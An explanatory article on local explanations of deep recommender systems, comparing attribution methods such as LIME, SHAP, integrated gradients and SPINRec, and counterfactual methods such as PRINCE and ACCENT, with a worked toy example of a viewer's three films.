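# Local explanations of deep recommender systems and their effect on human judgement

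## What is a local explanation of a recommendation?

A local explanation is an account of why a recommender system recommended a particular item to a particular user. It may be a line under a film poster, a set of numbers attached to past purchases, or a paragraph of text. A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person may want from a collection too large to search by hand. The items can be films, songs, news stories, products, scientific papers or job candidates. A deep recommender uses a neural network to compute a score for each item for a given user, then recommends the items with the highest scores. The reasons for a score are spread across so many learned parameters that nobody can simply read them.

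An explanation can be true to the network's computation, please the person who reads it, and help that person decide better. It can easily have one of these qualities without the others, though people often treat them as the same. A list of 200 exact numbers may match the computation perfectly without helping a viewer choose what to watch. She may like a friendly sentence that has nothing to do with the computation.

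### From a history to a top-K list

A recommender system works from a record of interactions, which are users' actions on items, such as views, purchases or ratings. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation, a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, holding a 1 where the user has interacted with the item and a 0 everywhere else. One row, x, is one person's history. The trained network f takes x and returns a score f(i, x) for every item i that the person has not yet interacted with. Sorting the scores from high to low ranks the items, and the user sees the first K, called the top-K list.

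In the film data that Nguyen and colleagues use, 6,037 people have interacted with about 95 of the 3,381 films each, so 97% of the table's cells hold a 0. A 0 can mean that someone dislikes the film or has never heard of it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until items that people did choose tend to score high. After that the parameters stay fixed, and anyone who wants to explain a recommendation can only change the input and see how the scores change.

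The input depends on the type of network. An autoencoder takes the whole row of zeros and ones, compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers and expands that list into a score for every item. In *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) compressed histories over as many as 41,140 songs into 200 numbers.

A sequence model takes items in the order the user reached them. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) describes a model that reads the user's most recent actions, adds a position marker to each item, and gives the earlier items different weights when it scores each candidate for the next item. Shuffling a history can change a sequence model's scores, but not those of an autoencoder of the kind just described.

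A graph neural network takes as its input the links between all users and all items. In *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020), each user and each item starts as an identifier with a learned vector (a list of numbers) and no other description. Each layer then replaces a vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. After two layers, a viewer's vector contains information from other people who watched the same films, so the input behind her recommendation includes what strangers watched.

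Diffusion recommenders borrow a technique from image generation. In *Diffusion Recommender Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) add random noise to a user's row of past interactions step by step and train a network to remove it. The recovered values rank the items the user has not seen. An image generator can start from pure noise, but Wang and colleagues keep the noise small because replacing the history entirely with noise would erase the user's preferences. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes some later models that use features of the user's past sequence to guide the removal of noise.

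*LLM Biases* (2026) divides language models for recommendation into two types. The first type takes the task in words. In a sample prompt from *SRBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, the model receives a list of the items a user has watched and must return only the item numbers of the most likely next ones, with no explanation. The second type represents each item as a short code in a special vocabulary. *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (2026) derives this code from the item's title, category and sometimes a brief description. The model then reads the user's history as a string of codes and writes the code of the next item.

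### Why the learned numbers give no reason

In early recommenders, explanations were largely a by-product of how the system chose items. *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods* (Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira, 2020) describes the item-to-item method, which measures the similarity of two films by dividing the number of people who watched both by the number who watched at least one. If 1,000 people watched the first film, 800 watched the second and 600 watched both, the similarity is 600/1,200, or 0.5. Because the calculation uses only these viewing counts, the system can recommend the second film to a viewer of the first and explain that people who watched the first also watched the second.

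More accurate methods lost this. Matrix factorisation, the step between the old methods and the deep ones, learns a vector for each user and each item, then scores the pair by multiplying the vectors place by place and adding up the results (their inner product). For a user vector (0.9, −0.4) and an item vector (0.7, 0.2), the first place contributes 0.63 and the second −0.08, giving a score of 0.55. If all the user and item vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, every score in the system stays the same, but the two places now contribute 0.325 and 0.225 to this one. The recommendations alone cannot settle which set of places is right, so a single place has no fixed meaning such as "likes slow thrillers". Shmaryahu and colleagues add that deep networks may contain thousands of these hidden variables, connected in complex ways, and they think it unlikely that even most of them stand for anything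 easy to understand.

A recommender can remain opaque even when its code is public. In January 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, announced that it would rank its feed with a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) adapted from the language model Grok-1. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that predictions of engagement replaced features that engineers had designed by hand. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann judged the published code less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions had revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Unlike a rule written by a programmer, a preference that a network has learned does not appear as a line of code that anyone can read.

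### Local, global, built-in, post-hoc

*A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes local from global explanations by what they explain. A global explanation describes how the recommender works in general, such as that it favours films whose audiences overlap with those of films already watched. A local explanation describes why one item is on one person's list. A viewer can have a correct global explanation and still not know which of the films she watched influenced a particular recommendation.

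The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A built-in explanation comes from the recommender's own structure, as in the item-to-item method. Such explanations "coincide with the model" (*Explainability in Music Recommender Systems*, 2022), but engineers must plan for them from the start. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the recommender unchanged. Engineers can therefore add one to a system that already works, but someone must then check whether the explanation matches that system.

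Examples in *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) show why the check is needed. An online shop may choose a product with a complex mixture of models and then print beneath it that 70% of the customer's friends bought it. The statistic can be accurate even if it played no part in the choice. Another method in the survey, by Peake and Wang, searches the interaction data for rules such as "people who watched this went on to watch that". If a rule happens to lead to the film that the network recommended, the rule becomes the explanation. Shmaryahu and colleagues report that Peake and Wang's rules covered at most 84% of recommendations, and both groups call this share "model fidelity". In the stricter sense, fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the recommender computes, and a rule can cover a recommendation without matching that computation.

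Local explanations of either origin use a few kinds of information. The wordings below, except the one for the graph path, follow those that Shmaryahu and colleagues showed to film viewers.

| Material | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Past interactions | You watched film A, and many people who like A also like this film. |
| Item features | You have liked other films by this director. |
| Similar users | 40% of the people who like the same films as you also like this one. |
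| Graph path | You watched A; Ben watched A too; Ben then watched this film. |
| Text | The plot summary resembles that of a film you liked. |

A language model can also write the whole explanation as a paragraph of text. Such an explanation is easy to read, but *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) points out that different chains of reasoning about the same history may stress different tastes and even lead to conflicting recommendations.

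### Two meanings of "why"

"Why this film?" can mean either "Which parts of the input raised the film's score?" or "What reason does this viewer have to watch it?" The answers may differ. A network that receives only viewing records may rank a film highly because its audience overlaps with that of two other films. The viewer may have good reason to watch it because her favourite actor plays the lead, a fact that was never in the data. "It stars an actor you love" then gives her a good reason to watch the film but is false as an explanation of its score.

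Shmaryahu and colleagues deliberately chose the second question. Two opaque recommenders, an autoencoder and a matrix factorisation, picked films for 207 participants, mostly engineering students. Six simple recommenders then scored the same films, and when one of them also gave a film a high score, its reason could be used as the explanation. Excluding popularity, at least one simple reason applied to 65% of the films. The participants were content with these explanations. When asked which properties of an explanation matter, they said it should be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they did not consider important was that it fully explain the mechanism.

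Their ratings also show that approval is weak evidence that a sentence explains a recommendation. On a scale from 1 to 5, "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you" scored 3.66 as an explanation, although it gives no reason. That is slightly higher than the explanation by similar users (3.59) and not much lower than the best-liked one (3.83).

Even when participants were not shown the reasons, films with a simple reason based on content or on other viewers received average ratings between 4.27 and 4.73, compared with 3.55 for films to which no reason applied. Such a reason may therefore carry information about whether a film suits someone, even though it reveals nothing about the network. So if an explained film receives a higher rating, the explanation is not necessarily the cause.

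### Ana's three films

A small invented case makes the first question precise. Ana has watched films A, B and C, and her service recommends film X. Suppose that someone could delete any part of her history and run the network again. There are eight possible histories, and X gets these scores:

| Films left in Ana's history | Score of X |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.65 |
| B | 0.65 |
| C | 0.20 |
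| A and B | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.70 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

The list holds one film (K = 1). The runner-up, film Y, stays at 0.60, so the service recommends X whenever X scores above 0.60.

Even in this toy example, B's contribution depends on what else Ana has watched. Adding B would raise X's score by 0.55 if she had watched nothing, but by only 0.10 if she had already watched A and C. B's contribution therefore has no single value until someone chooses a rule for dividing the credit, which attribution methods provide. Either A or B alone is also enough to rank X above Y.

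Holding Y's score fixed is a simplification. In a real system it would change too, because the network recomputes every score from the shortened history. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recompute an item's rank each time they remove something from the history. The autoencoder by Liang and colleagues links the scores even more tightly, because it turns them into probabilities that must add up to 1 over the whole catalogue. If one film's probability falls, the combined probability of the others rises by the same amount. Deleting film A could therefore make X lose its place because X's score fell, Y's score rose, or both.

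### The decision that remains with the person

Ana can ignore the recommendation, and so can a recruiter whose software ranks a candidate first. A joint decision is one a person makes after seeing a system's recommendation, while free to decide otherwise. Its quality depends on both the recommender's accuracy and the person's ability to notice when the recommender is wrong.

In *Assessing the Quality of Data-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Petraitytė and Slotkienė (2026) repeat the usual claims that explanations can make a system more transparent, increase trust and support better decisions. The claim to test is the last one, that people who see the reasons for recommendations can better tell good ones from bad ones.

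The argument for it is sensible. Ana's viewing record contains a 1 for film A, but not the fact that she watched it with her sister and hated it. If the service tells her that A helped put X on her screen, she can correct for this missing information. But she may overcorrect and dismiss X immediately, even though the table shows X scoring 0.70 without A, still ahead of Y. An explanation may also make every recommendation more persuasive without helping her tell good films from bad, in which case she will accept more of both.

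To find out which of these happens, researchers need to know how good the recommendations were as well as how often people accepted them. There is less of this evidence than one might expect. Petraitytė and Slotkienė reviewed 13 studies of explanation quality published between 2021 and 2026. The sample was small, came from two databases, and included related systems such as one for diagnosing skin cancer. Nine studies reported precision and recall, which measure predictive accuracy. Only two examined whether the explanations were effective for the people using them.

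## How is credit for a recommendation divided among a user's past actions?

The simplest rule is to delete one past action at a time and see how far the score falls. Let v(S) be the score of film X when only the films in S remain in Ana's history. The credit for film A is then v(A, B, C) − v(B, C), or 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. B also gets 0.10 and C gets 0.05. The credits total 0.25, although Ana's history raised the score by 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80.

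The rest is missing because A and B can substitute for each other. When one is deleted, the other still provides most of the lift, so deleting them one at a time understates the contribution of each. Long histories make this worse. If a viewer has watched forty crime films and the service recommends another, deleting any one of them may hardly change the score, so this rule would give almost no credit to any of the forty.

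The rule at least needs few runs of the recommender, one for the full history and one for each past action. Anyone who can submit an altered history and read the score can use it. Most other attribution methods either examine many more altered histories or need access to the inside of the network.

### Fitting a line to altered histories

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes films in many random combinations, runs the recommender on each shortened history and fits a linear formula to the scores. Roberts, Elahi and Chandrashekar (2022), in *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP*, apply it to film histories. They write each shortened history as a row z, with a 1 for every film kept and a 0 for every film deleted. For a history of d films, LIME chooses a constant φ₀ and the credits φ₁ to φ_d that minimise

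Σ π(z) · [v(z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d)]² + Ω(φ)

The sum runs over the sampled histories. The weight π(z) is larger for histories closer to the original, and Ω(φ) is a penalty that keeps the formula simple.

Ana has only eight possible histories, so her case needs no random sampling. Suppose each deleted film halves a history's weight, from 1 for the full history down to 1/8 for the empty one. Without the penalty, the best-fitting line gives A and B 0.24 each and C 0.06. If all eight histories have the same weight, A and B get 0.31 each and C still gets 0.06. As the weights fall off more steeply, the credits shrink towards the single-deletion values of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The credits therefore depend on a choice of how near a history must be to count as "local".

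The line's prediction may also differ from the score it is supposed to explain. The recommender's score for Ana's full history is 0.80, but the line predicts 0.85 with halved weights and 0.91 with equal weights.

LIME needs only the network's scores, not its parameters. It runs the network once for each sampled history, and Roberts and colleagues used 5,000 samples per explanation.

### Averaging over every order

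SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a payment among players who earned it together. For Ana, the calculation starts with an empty history and adds her films back one at a time. Each film gets credit for the rise in X's score when that film is added. Because the rise depends on which films are already there, the calculation goes through all six possible orders and averages each film's credit.

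| Order of entry | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.067 |

Every order distributes exactly 0.70, so the averages also add up to 0.70, apart from rounding. Roberts and colleagues call this property completeness, though it has other names. A and B now share the credit for the lift that either could have provided alone.

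For a history of d films, the same calculation in general form is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of past films without film i, and |S| is the number of films in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the films in S enter before i.

Deleting A lowers X's score from 0.80 to 0.70, which is still above film Y's 0.60, so X keeps its place on Ana's list. A Shapley value is easy to misread as the effect of such a deletion. Subtracting A's 0.317 from 0.80 gives 0.483, which would wrongly suggest that X falls below Y and drops off the list.

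The difficulty with SHAP is its cost. Three films give 2³ = 8 histories. The 95 or so films of an average user in the data of Nguyen and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁸. Kernel SHAP, the version that Roberts and colleagues use, therefore treats the task as a regression like LIME's, with the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of films kept and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight becomes infinite for the empty history (k = 0) and the full one (k = d), which forces the line through both scores. Fitted to all of Ana's histories, this line gives exactly the averages in the table. For a long history the software fits it to a sample, and the credits are then estimates.

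The credits also depend on how the recommender scores films for a user with an empty history. Roberts and colleagues studied the autoencoder by Liang and colleagues, which still scores every film when its input is all zeros, and those scores follow the films' popularity. The credits then explain why X scores higher for Ana than for someone the service knows nothing about, and none of her films gets credit for the 0.10 that comes from X's general popularity.

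### Short and long histories

Roberts and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP on the top-ranked film for each of 10,000 users outside the training data. Both methods could use 5,000 altered histories. The researchers then deleted up to 30 of each user's past films in batches, starting with those given the most credit. A larger drop in the top-ranked film's position meant that the method had better identified the past films behind the recommendation.

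SHAP did better overall. But when Roberts and colleagues sorted the users into eight equal groups by how much they had watched, SHAP was clearly ahead for the shortest histories and LIME for the longest.

They attribute the reversal to completeness. SHAP's line must pass through two known scores, so it varies less between random samples than LIME's unconstrained line but fits the histories in between less well. For short histories the gain in stability was large and the loss of fit small, while the reverse was true for long histories. Adding the same constraint to LIME supported this account. The combined method, CLIMB, ran as fast as LIME, and its results did not differ significantly from SHAP's for the first 20 films deleted.

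In this test, a film the user had already seen could evidently rank first, because the autoencoder reconstructs its own input. For *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, all three methods list that same film as the most important item in the user's history. A working service would normally leave such films out, so the test is less like real use.

Short histories are common. In the Amazon fashion data that Nguyen and colleagues use, customers have on average fewer than six recorded interactions. An exact Shapley calculation for six interactions needs only 64 runs, so there is little need to choose between approximations. The choice becomes a problem for people with dozens or hundreds of past actions.

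### Altered users who could not exist

Randomly deleting films from Ana's history can leave the third film of a trilogy without the other two. The network still returns a score, but it learned from real histories, so its behaviour on the altered history may have little to do with its behaviour on Ana's full history.

*Towards explaining recommendations through local surrogate models* (Nóbrega and Marinho, 2019) introduced LIME-RS, an adaptation of LIME to recommendation. LIME-RS samples only real records from the data rather than altering a record at random. *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why with a record of a user called James and *The Matrix*. Altering that record at random could turn the film into a western. LIME-RS also samples popular items more often. In this form, it credits properties of films,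 such as genres, rather than James's past actions.

Anelli and colleagues tested how reliable these credits are. They used three film datasets and two genre-based recommenders, a nearest-neighbour method that also uses viewing records and a vector space model that matches users and films by content. For the first film on each user's list, they ran LIME-RS ten times, changing only the random seed. In the table, each repeated-genre column covers one place in the explanation and gives the average share of the ten runs in which the most frequent genre took that place. The last column counts explanations whose leading genre was not among the film's actual genres.

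| Data | Recommender | Top genre repeated | Fifth genre repeated | Top genre wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Nearest-neighbour | 91% | 57% | 28% |
| MovieLens 1M | Vector space | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| MovieLens Small | Nearest-neighbour | 88% | 56% | 24% |
| MovieLens Small | Vector space | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Yahoo! Movies | Nearest-neighbour | 92% | 58% | 36% |
| Yahoo! Movies | Vector space | 97% | 91% | 10% |

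Every row uses the same explainer, yet the share of wrong leading genres ranges from 10% to 54%. The ranking of the recommenders also changes with the dataset. The vector space model has a higher share of wrong leading genres on both MovieLens sets but a much lower share on Yahoo! Movies. Getting the same result on repeated runs does not show that the result is accurate. On MovieLens Small, LIME-RS gave the vector space model the same leading genre 95% of the time but was wrong in 44% of cases.

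In a linear formula, a genre that the film lacks has the value 0, so it adds nothing to that film's score, however large its weight. An explanation that leads with such a genre therefore describes the sampled films around the recommendation rather than the recommended film. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022) call the method's behaviour "strongly model-dependent" in *An analysis of local explanation with LIME-RS*, a shorter account of the same experiment.

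It is unclear how much of this applies to deep recommenders, since neither recommender in the test was a neural network and both ranked films poorly. On a standard measure of ranking quality for MovieLens 1M, they scored 0.023 and 0.017, while recommending the most popular films scored 0.085. Anelli and colleagues suspect that popularity bias and limited genre data partly caused the low scores.

### Sampling closer to the user

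*Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations*, by Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux, proposes LIRE as a fix. LIRE again divides credit among the films a user has rated. It makes near-copies of the user by changing each rating with a probability of 10%, raising or lowering it by a random amount rather than deleting it or swapping the film. For example, a four-star rating may become three and a half. LIRE then fits a linear formula to the recommender's predictions for these near-copies, with a penalty that sets most credits to zero.

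Matrix factorisation needs an extra step because an invented user has no learned vector. LIRE searches for the vector that best reproduces the altered ratings and uses it to predict the missing rating. Networks that take a user's history as input can score an altered history without this step.

For randomly chosen pairs of users and films, LIRE and LIME-RS reproduced the recommender's ratings about equally well, with average errors of 0.47 and 0.39 on a five-star scale, not a significant difference. For each user's top recommendation, LIRE's error was 0.89 and LIME-RS's was 1.59. Chanson and colleagues explain that LIME-RS builds its sample mostly by swapping in other films, most of which score lower than the top one. Testing only random pairs would not have revealed this weakness, even though people want explanations for the top of the list.

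They also built an artificial recommender that computed its rating as a weighted sum of the user's ratings for 10 films out of a catalogue of 9,724, so they knew which films an explainer should find. LIRE found 21% of them, compared with 5% for a random pick from the user's rated films. LIME-RS found none because, in the setting they used, it keeps the user fixed and varies only the film, so it can't measure the effect of changing the user's ratings.

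A harder version had one rule for users close to the person in question and another for everyone else, with five films in each. LIRE recovered 33% of the films in the nearby rule and 7% of those in the distant one, so it picked up local behaviour. LIME-RS recovered 4% and 1%. But LIRE took 27 seconds per explanation, mostly to search for new user vectors, while LIME-RS took 1.6 seconds with code that its developers had not optimised.

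*Pairwise loss regularization for recommendations explanation*, a follow-up by Chanson, Labroche and colleagues, trains the linear formula to reproduce which of two altered users gets the higher score. A small additional penalty keeps the predicted ratings realistic. This version recovered 79% of the films in an artificial recommender of the same kind, with an average rating error of 0.08. These results are far better, but the artificial recommender is itself linear, so a linear formula can match it perfectly, which is not generally true of a deep network.

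### Adding up slopes along a path

Someone who has the network's parameters can use gradients instead of sampling altered histories. The gradient of a score gives, for each input, the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes these rates for all inputs at once.

The slope at the user's actual history can be badly misleading, however. Roberts and colleagues repeat an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline and adding up the slopes on the way to the actual input. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, apply the idea to recommenders. For a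 history x and a baseline history b, the credit for item i is

mᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + t(x − b)] dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the user's history. The credits add up to the difference between the scores for the history and the baseline, so integrated gradients also have the completeness property. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps.

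Moving along the line means giving the network fractions of films. Ana's table has no entry for half of film A, so the example needs an assumption about the scores in between. Let a, b and c now be the fractions of films A, B and C in her history, and let the network compute

0.10 + 0.55a + 0.55b + 0.10c − 0.45ab − 0.05ac − 0.05bc + 0.05abc

This formula reproduces all eight scores in the table. The slope for A is 0.55 at the empty history and 0.10 at the full history, where it equals A's single-deletion credit. On the straight line between the two histories, where a = b = c = t, the slope is 0.55 − 0.50t + 0.05t², and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives A a credit of 0.317. B also gets 0.317 and C gets 0.067. These credits equal the Shapley values.

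The agreement depends on the assumption. If the network uses a² wherever the formula has a, all eight scores stay the same, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. But the credits become 0.242 for A, 0.388 for B and 0.071 for C. B now gets far more credit than A, although the two are interchangeable in every history Ana could have. Gradient methods are fast partly because they rely on the network's behaviour at fractional inputs, which the eight scores do not determine.

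### Choosing whom to compare the user with

The usual baseline is a history of zeros. Barkan and colleagues object that it represents an unrealistic user and hides some of the information the network uses. An item that Ana has not watched is 0 in both her history and the baseline, so it stays at 0 along the whole path and gets no credit. But a recommender may respond to what a user has not watched. For example, it might rank a children's film lower for someone who has watched hundreds of films, none of them for children.

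Their method, SPINRec, uses the histories of real users as baselines. Suppose the baseline is a viewer who has watched only film A, for whom X scores 0.65. That leaves only 0.15 to divide. By the first formula above, B gets 0.10, C gets 0.05 and A gets nothing, because both viewers have watched it. A's credit falls from 0.317 to zero, although neither Ana nor the recommender has changed, because the credits now explain why X scores higher for Ana than for this other viewer. If the other viewer has also watched a film D that Ana has not, then D gets credit or blame for being absent from her history.

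Any single comparison may be a poor one, so SPINRec samples several users and calculates a set of credits for each. It then tests each set by changing Ana's history and measuring how the recommendation changes, and keeps the set that scores best on a chosen fidelity measure. In the test that Barkan and colleagues report, results stopped improving noticeably after about ten sampled users. The tests account for most of the computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of sampled users, the size of the network, the number of tests and the size of the catalogue. SPINRec needs gradients, although Barkan and colleagues call it model-agnostic, so an outside researcher who can only submit histories and read scores could use LIME or SHAP but not SPINRec.

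They compared it with other explainers on three recommenders: matrix factorisation, a variational autoencoder, and neural collaborative filtering, which combines factorisation with a neural network. The numbers below come from MovieLens 1M. The test deletes a user's past films in order of credit and measures how often the recommended film is still in the top five, averaged over the deletion steps. A lower score is better.

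| Explainer | Matrix factorisation | Autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| Path integration without sampling | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |

FIA uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would have turned out if it had been trained without a particular data point. Cosine similarity ranks past films by how closely they resemble the recommended one, without running the recommender.

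SPINRec leads in all three columns, and Barkan and colleagues report the same pattern on Yahoo! music data. But ordinary path integration comes close, especially for matrix factorisation, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that standard path methods fail on recommendation data. The larger gains for the two neural recommenders are consistent with the idea that these networks make more use of what a person has not watched. The tests cannot confirm this because they delete only films in the history, so they do not measure whether the credit given to absent films is correct.

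The selection step also makes the comparison hard to interpret. SPINRec generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one with the best fidelity score, while path integration without sampling generates only one. Some of SPINRec's advantage may therefore come from the selection rather than from better baselines. The selection is legitimate, since a service could run it for each real explanation, but it partly accounts for good results on closely related fidelity measures.

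Even with the best methods of assigning credit, a short list of past films leaves much of a recommendation unexplained. Using the autoencoder, Barkan and colleagues deleted the four past films to which SPINRec gave the most credit. The recommended film still stayed in the top five in 69% of cases. The figure was 77% for path integration without sampling and 98% for SHAP. Many recommendations apparently depend on more films than a one-line explanation under a poster could list.

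SHAP came last in the test by Barkan and colleagues, behind cosine similarity, but beat LIME in the experiment by Roberts and colleagues. The two tests used different versions of SHAP. Roberts and colleagues sampled up to 5,000 altered histories for each user, while Barkan and colleagues used an adaptation that relies on clustering and a far coarser sample. The Shapley value has an exact definition, but programs called SHAP can approximate it very differently.

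### Training a second network to find the important films

LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations) does most of its work in advance, by training a second network on many users' histories. The network learns to produce a mask, m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each past action. Training changes the histories according to the mask and rewards masks that give high numbers to the actions the recommendation depends on. A penalty on the sum of the mask's values (an L1 penalty) pushes most of them towards zero.

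Once trained, the second network can explain a new recommendation much faster than SPINRec, without searching through altered histories. This speed is useful for a service with millions of recommendations to explain, but much less so for a researcher examining twenty. Since the second network learns the behaviour of one particular recommender, a new version of the recommender may also require a new explainer.

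In tests by Barkan and colleagues, LXR ranks between path integration and LIME-RS. Nguyen and colleagues did not include path integration in their comparison, but they found that LXR did better than LIME-RS and SHAP in most tests with matrix factorisation.

A mask for Ana might hold 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. These values rank her films, but they are not shares of the 0.70 and need not add up to a fixed total. Nguyen and colleagues turn a mask into a list by keeping every action with a value above 0.5, which for Ana means A and B. Deleting both lowers X's score to 0.20, below film Y's 0.60.

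## What would have to change for the item not to be recommended?

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of past actions whose removal drops the recommended item from the top-K list. For a user with history H and a recommended item i, the task is to

minimise |E| over all sets E ⊆ H, subject to rank(i, H without E) > K

Here |E| is the number of actions removed, and the rank is the item's position after the recommender scores everything again without them. Unlike an attribution, which gives each past action a number, a counterfactual explanation lists actions whose removal would stop the item from being recommended. Anyone able to run the recommender can check that claim.

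Ana's history is short enough to try every removal. Her list holds one film, and film Y scores 0.60.

| Films removed | Score of X | Film recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | X |
| B | 0.70 | X |
| C | 0.75 | X |
| A and B | 0.20 | Y |
| A and C | 0.65 | X |
| B and C | 0.65 | X |
| A, B and C | 0.10 | Y |

Removing just one of the items Ana watched would not change the recommendation, and A and B are the only pair whose removal would. Ana could therefore read, "If you had not watched A and B, we would have recommended Y."

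That sentence means that either film alone is enough to keep X first, so both have to be removed. It is easy to misread as saying that X needed both films, but in that case removing one would have been enough, and the explanation would include only one. A long counterfactual explanation is therefore a sign that the recommendation is hard to change.

Shapley values and single-deletion credits rank Ana's films in the same order, but neither shows how many films must be removed before X loses its 0.20 lead over Y. Shapley values overstate the effect of removing A alone, while single-deletion credits understate the effect of removing A and B together. The single-deletion credits for A and B are 0.10 each, which would only bring X level with Y and suggests that C must be removed too, but removing A and B actually lowers X's score by 0.60.

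The counterfactual explanation also omits C, which raised X's score a little, and it depends on the scores of competing films. If Y had scored 0.72, removing either A or B alone would have been enough to stop X being recommended. There would then be two equally short explanations, each naming one film, while X's attributions would be unchanged.

Ana's three films give only seven combinations to remove. A viewer with 95 films has 4,465 pairs, 138,415 triples and about 58 million sets of five to try, so the methods below mostly differ in how they avoid trying them all.

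### An exact answer for a random walk

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) showed that for one kind of recommender, a quick search always finds the smallest set. The recommender uses a graph of users, items, reviews and categories rather than a neural network. An imaginary walker starts at Ana and follows links at random, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to her. Items where the walker spends more of its time in the long run get higher scores.

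PRINCE removes only links that stand for the user's own actions, such as purchases, ratings and reviews. Its shortcut comes from splitting each walk at the last visit to Ana. The part before that visit multiplies every item's score by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. After it, the walker leaves through one of Ana's remaining actions and never comes back, so her other actions no longer matter. Each action a therefore makes a fixed contribution to the contest between X and Y:

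d(a) = W(a) · [P(a, X) − P(a, Y)]

W(a) is the probability that the walker leaves Ana through action a. P(a, X) is the score of X for a walk that starts from the item Ana acted on in a, in a graph without any of Ana's actions. X outranks Y exactly when the contributions of the remaining actions add up to more than zero. PRINCE sorts the actions by contribution and removes the largest first until the sum turns negative. It does this for every candidate replacement Y and keeps the shortest list of removed actions.

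In a small example by Ghazimatin and colleagues, a user has two actions, with contributions of 0.095 and −0.022. These sum to 0.073, so the first item leads, scoring 0.160 against 0.085. Without the first action, only −0.022 remains, and the second item leads by 0.110 to 0.078.

The search takes polynomial time, so the work does not double with each extra action, as it would if PRINCE tried every subset. But this guarantee depends on the recommender. A's contribution for Ana depends on what else she has watched, so it has no fixed value to sort by. A deep network generally behaves more like Ana's table than like the random walk.

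### Estimating what a missing action would have changed

Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, carried the idea over to neural networks with a method called ACCENT. It relies on influence functions, which also underlie FIA in the fidelity tests above. For parameters θ, n training examples and a missing example z, they estimate the change in the parameters without training the model again:

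θ(without z) − θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

L is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Its gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which the parameters would fit z worse, and they tend to move that way when z is removed. H is the Hessian (not the history H above), a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. Parameters that the other examples constrain tightly will move very little.

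A neural network has too many parameters for the full calculation, so ACCENT uses FIA, a faster version that assumes a missing action affects only the learned vectors of the user and the item involved. ACCENT then puts the adjusted vectors into the recommender to get new scores.

ACCENT ranks a user's past actions by how much each affects the score gap between the recommended item, X, and a rival, Y. Suppose one film in a viewer's history raised X's score by 0.15 and Y's by 0.14, while another raised X's by 0.12 and lowered Y's by 0.10. Removing the first film narrows X's lead by only 0.01, even though it raised X's score more, while removing the second narrows the lead by 0.22. ACCENT adds actions to a set in this order until their combined estimated effect exceeds the lead, repeats the search for each rival in the original top-K list, and returns the shortest set. For one MovieLens user,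 it found that without *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil* instead of *The Godfather: Part II*.

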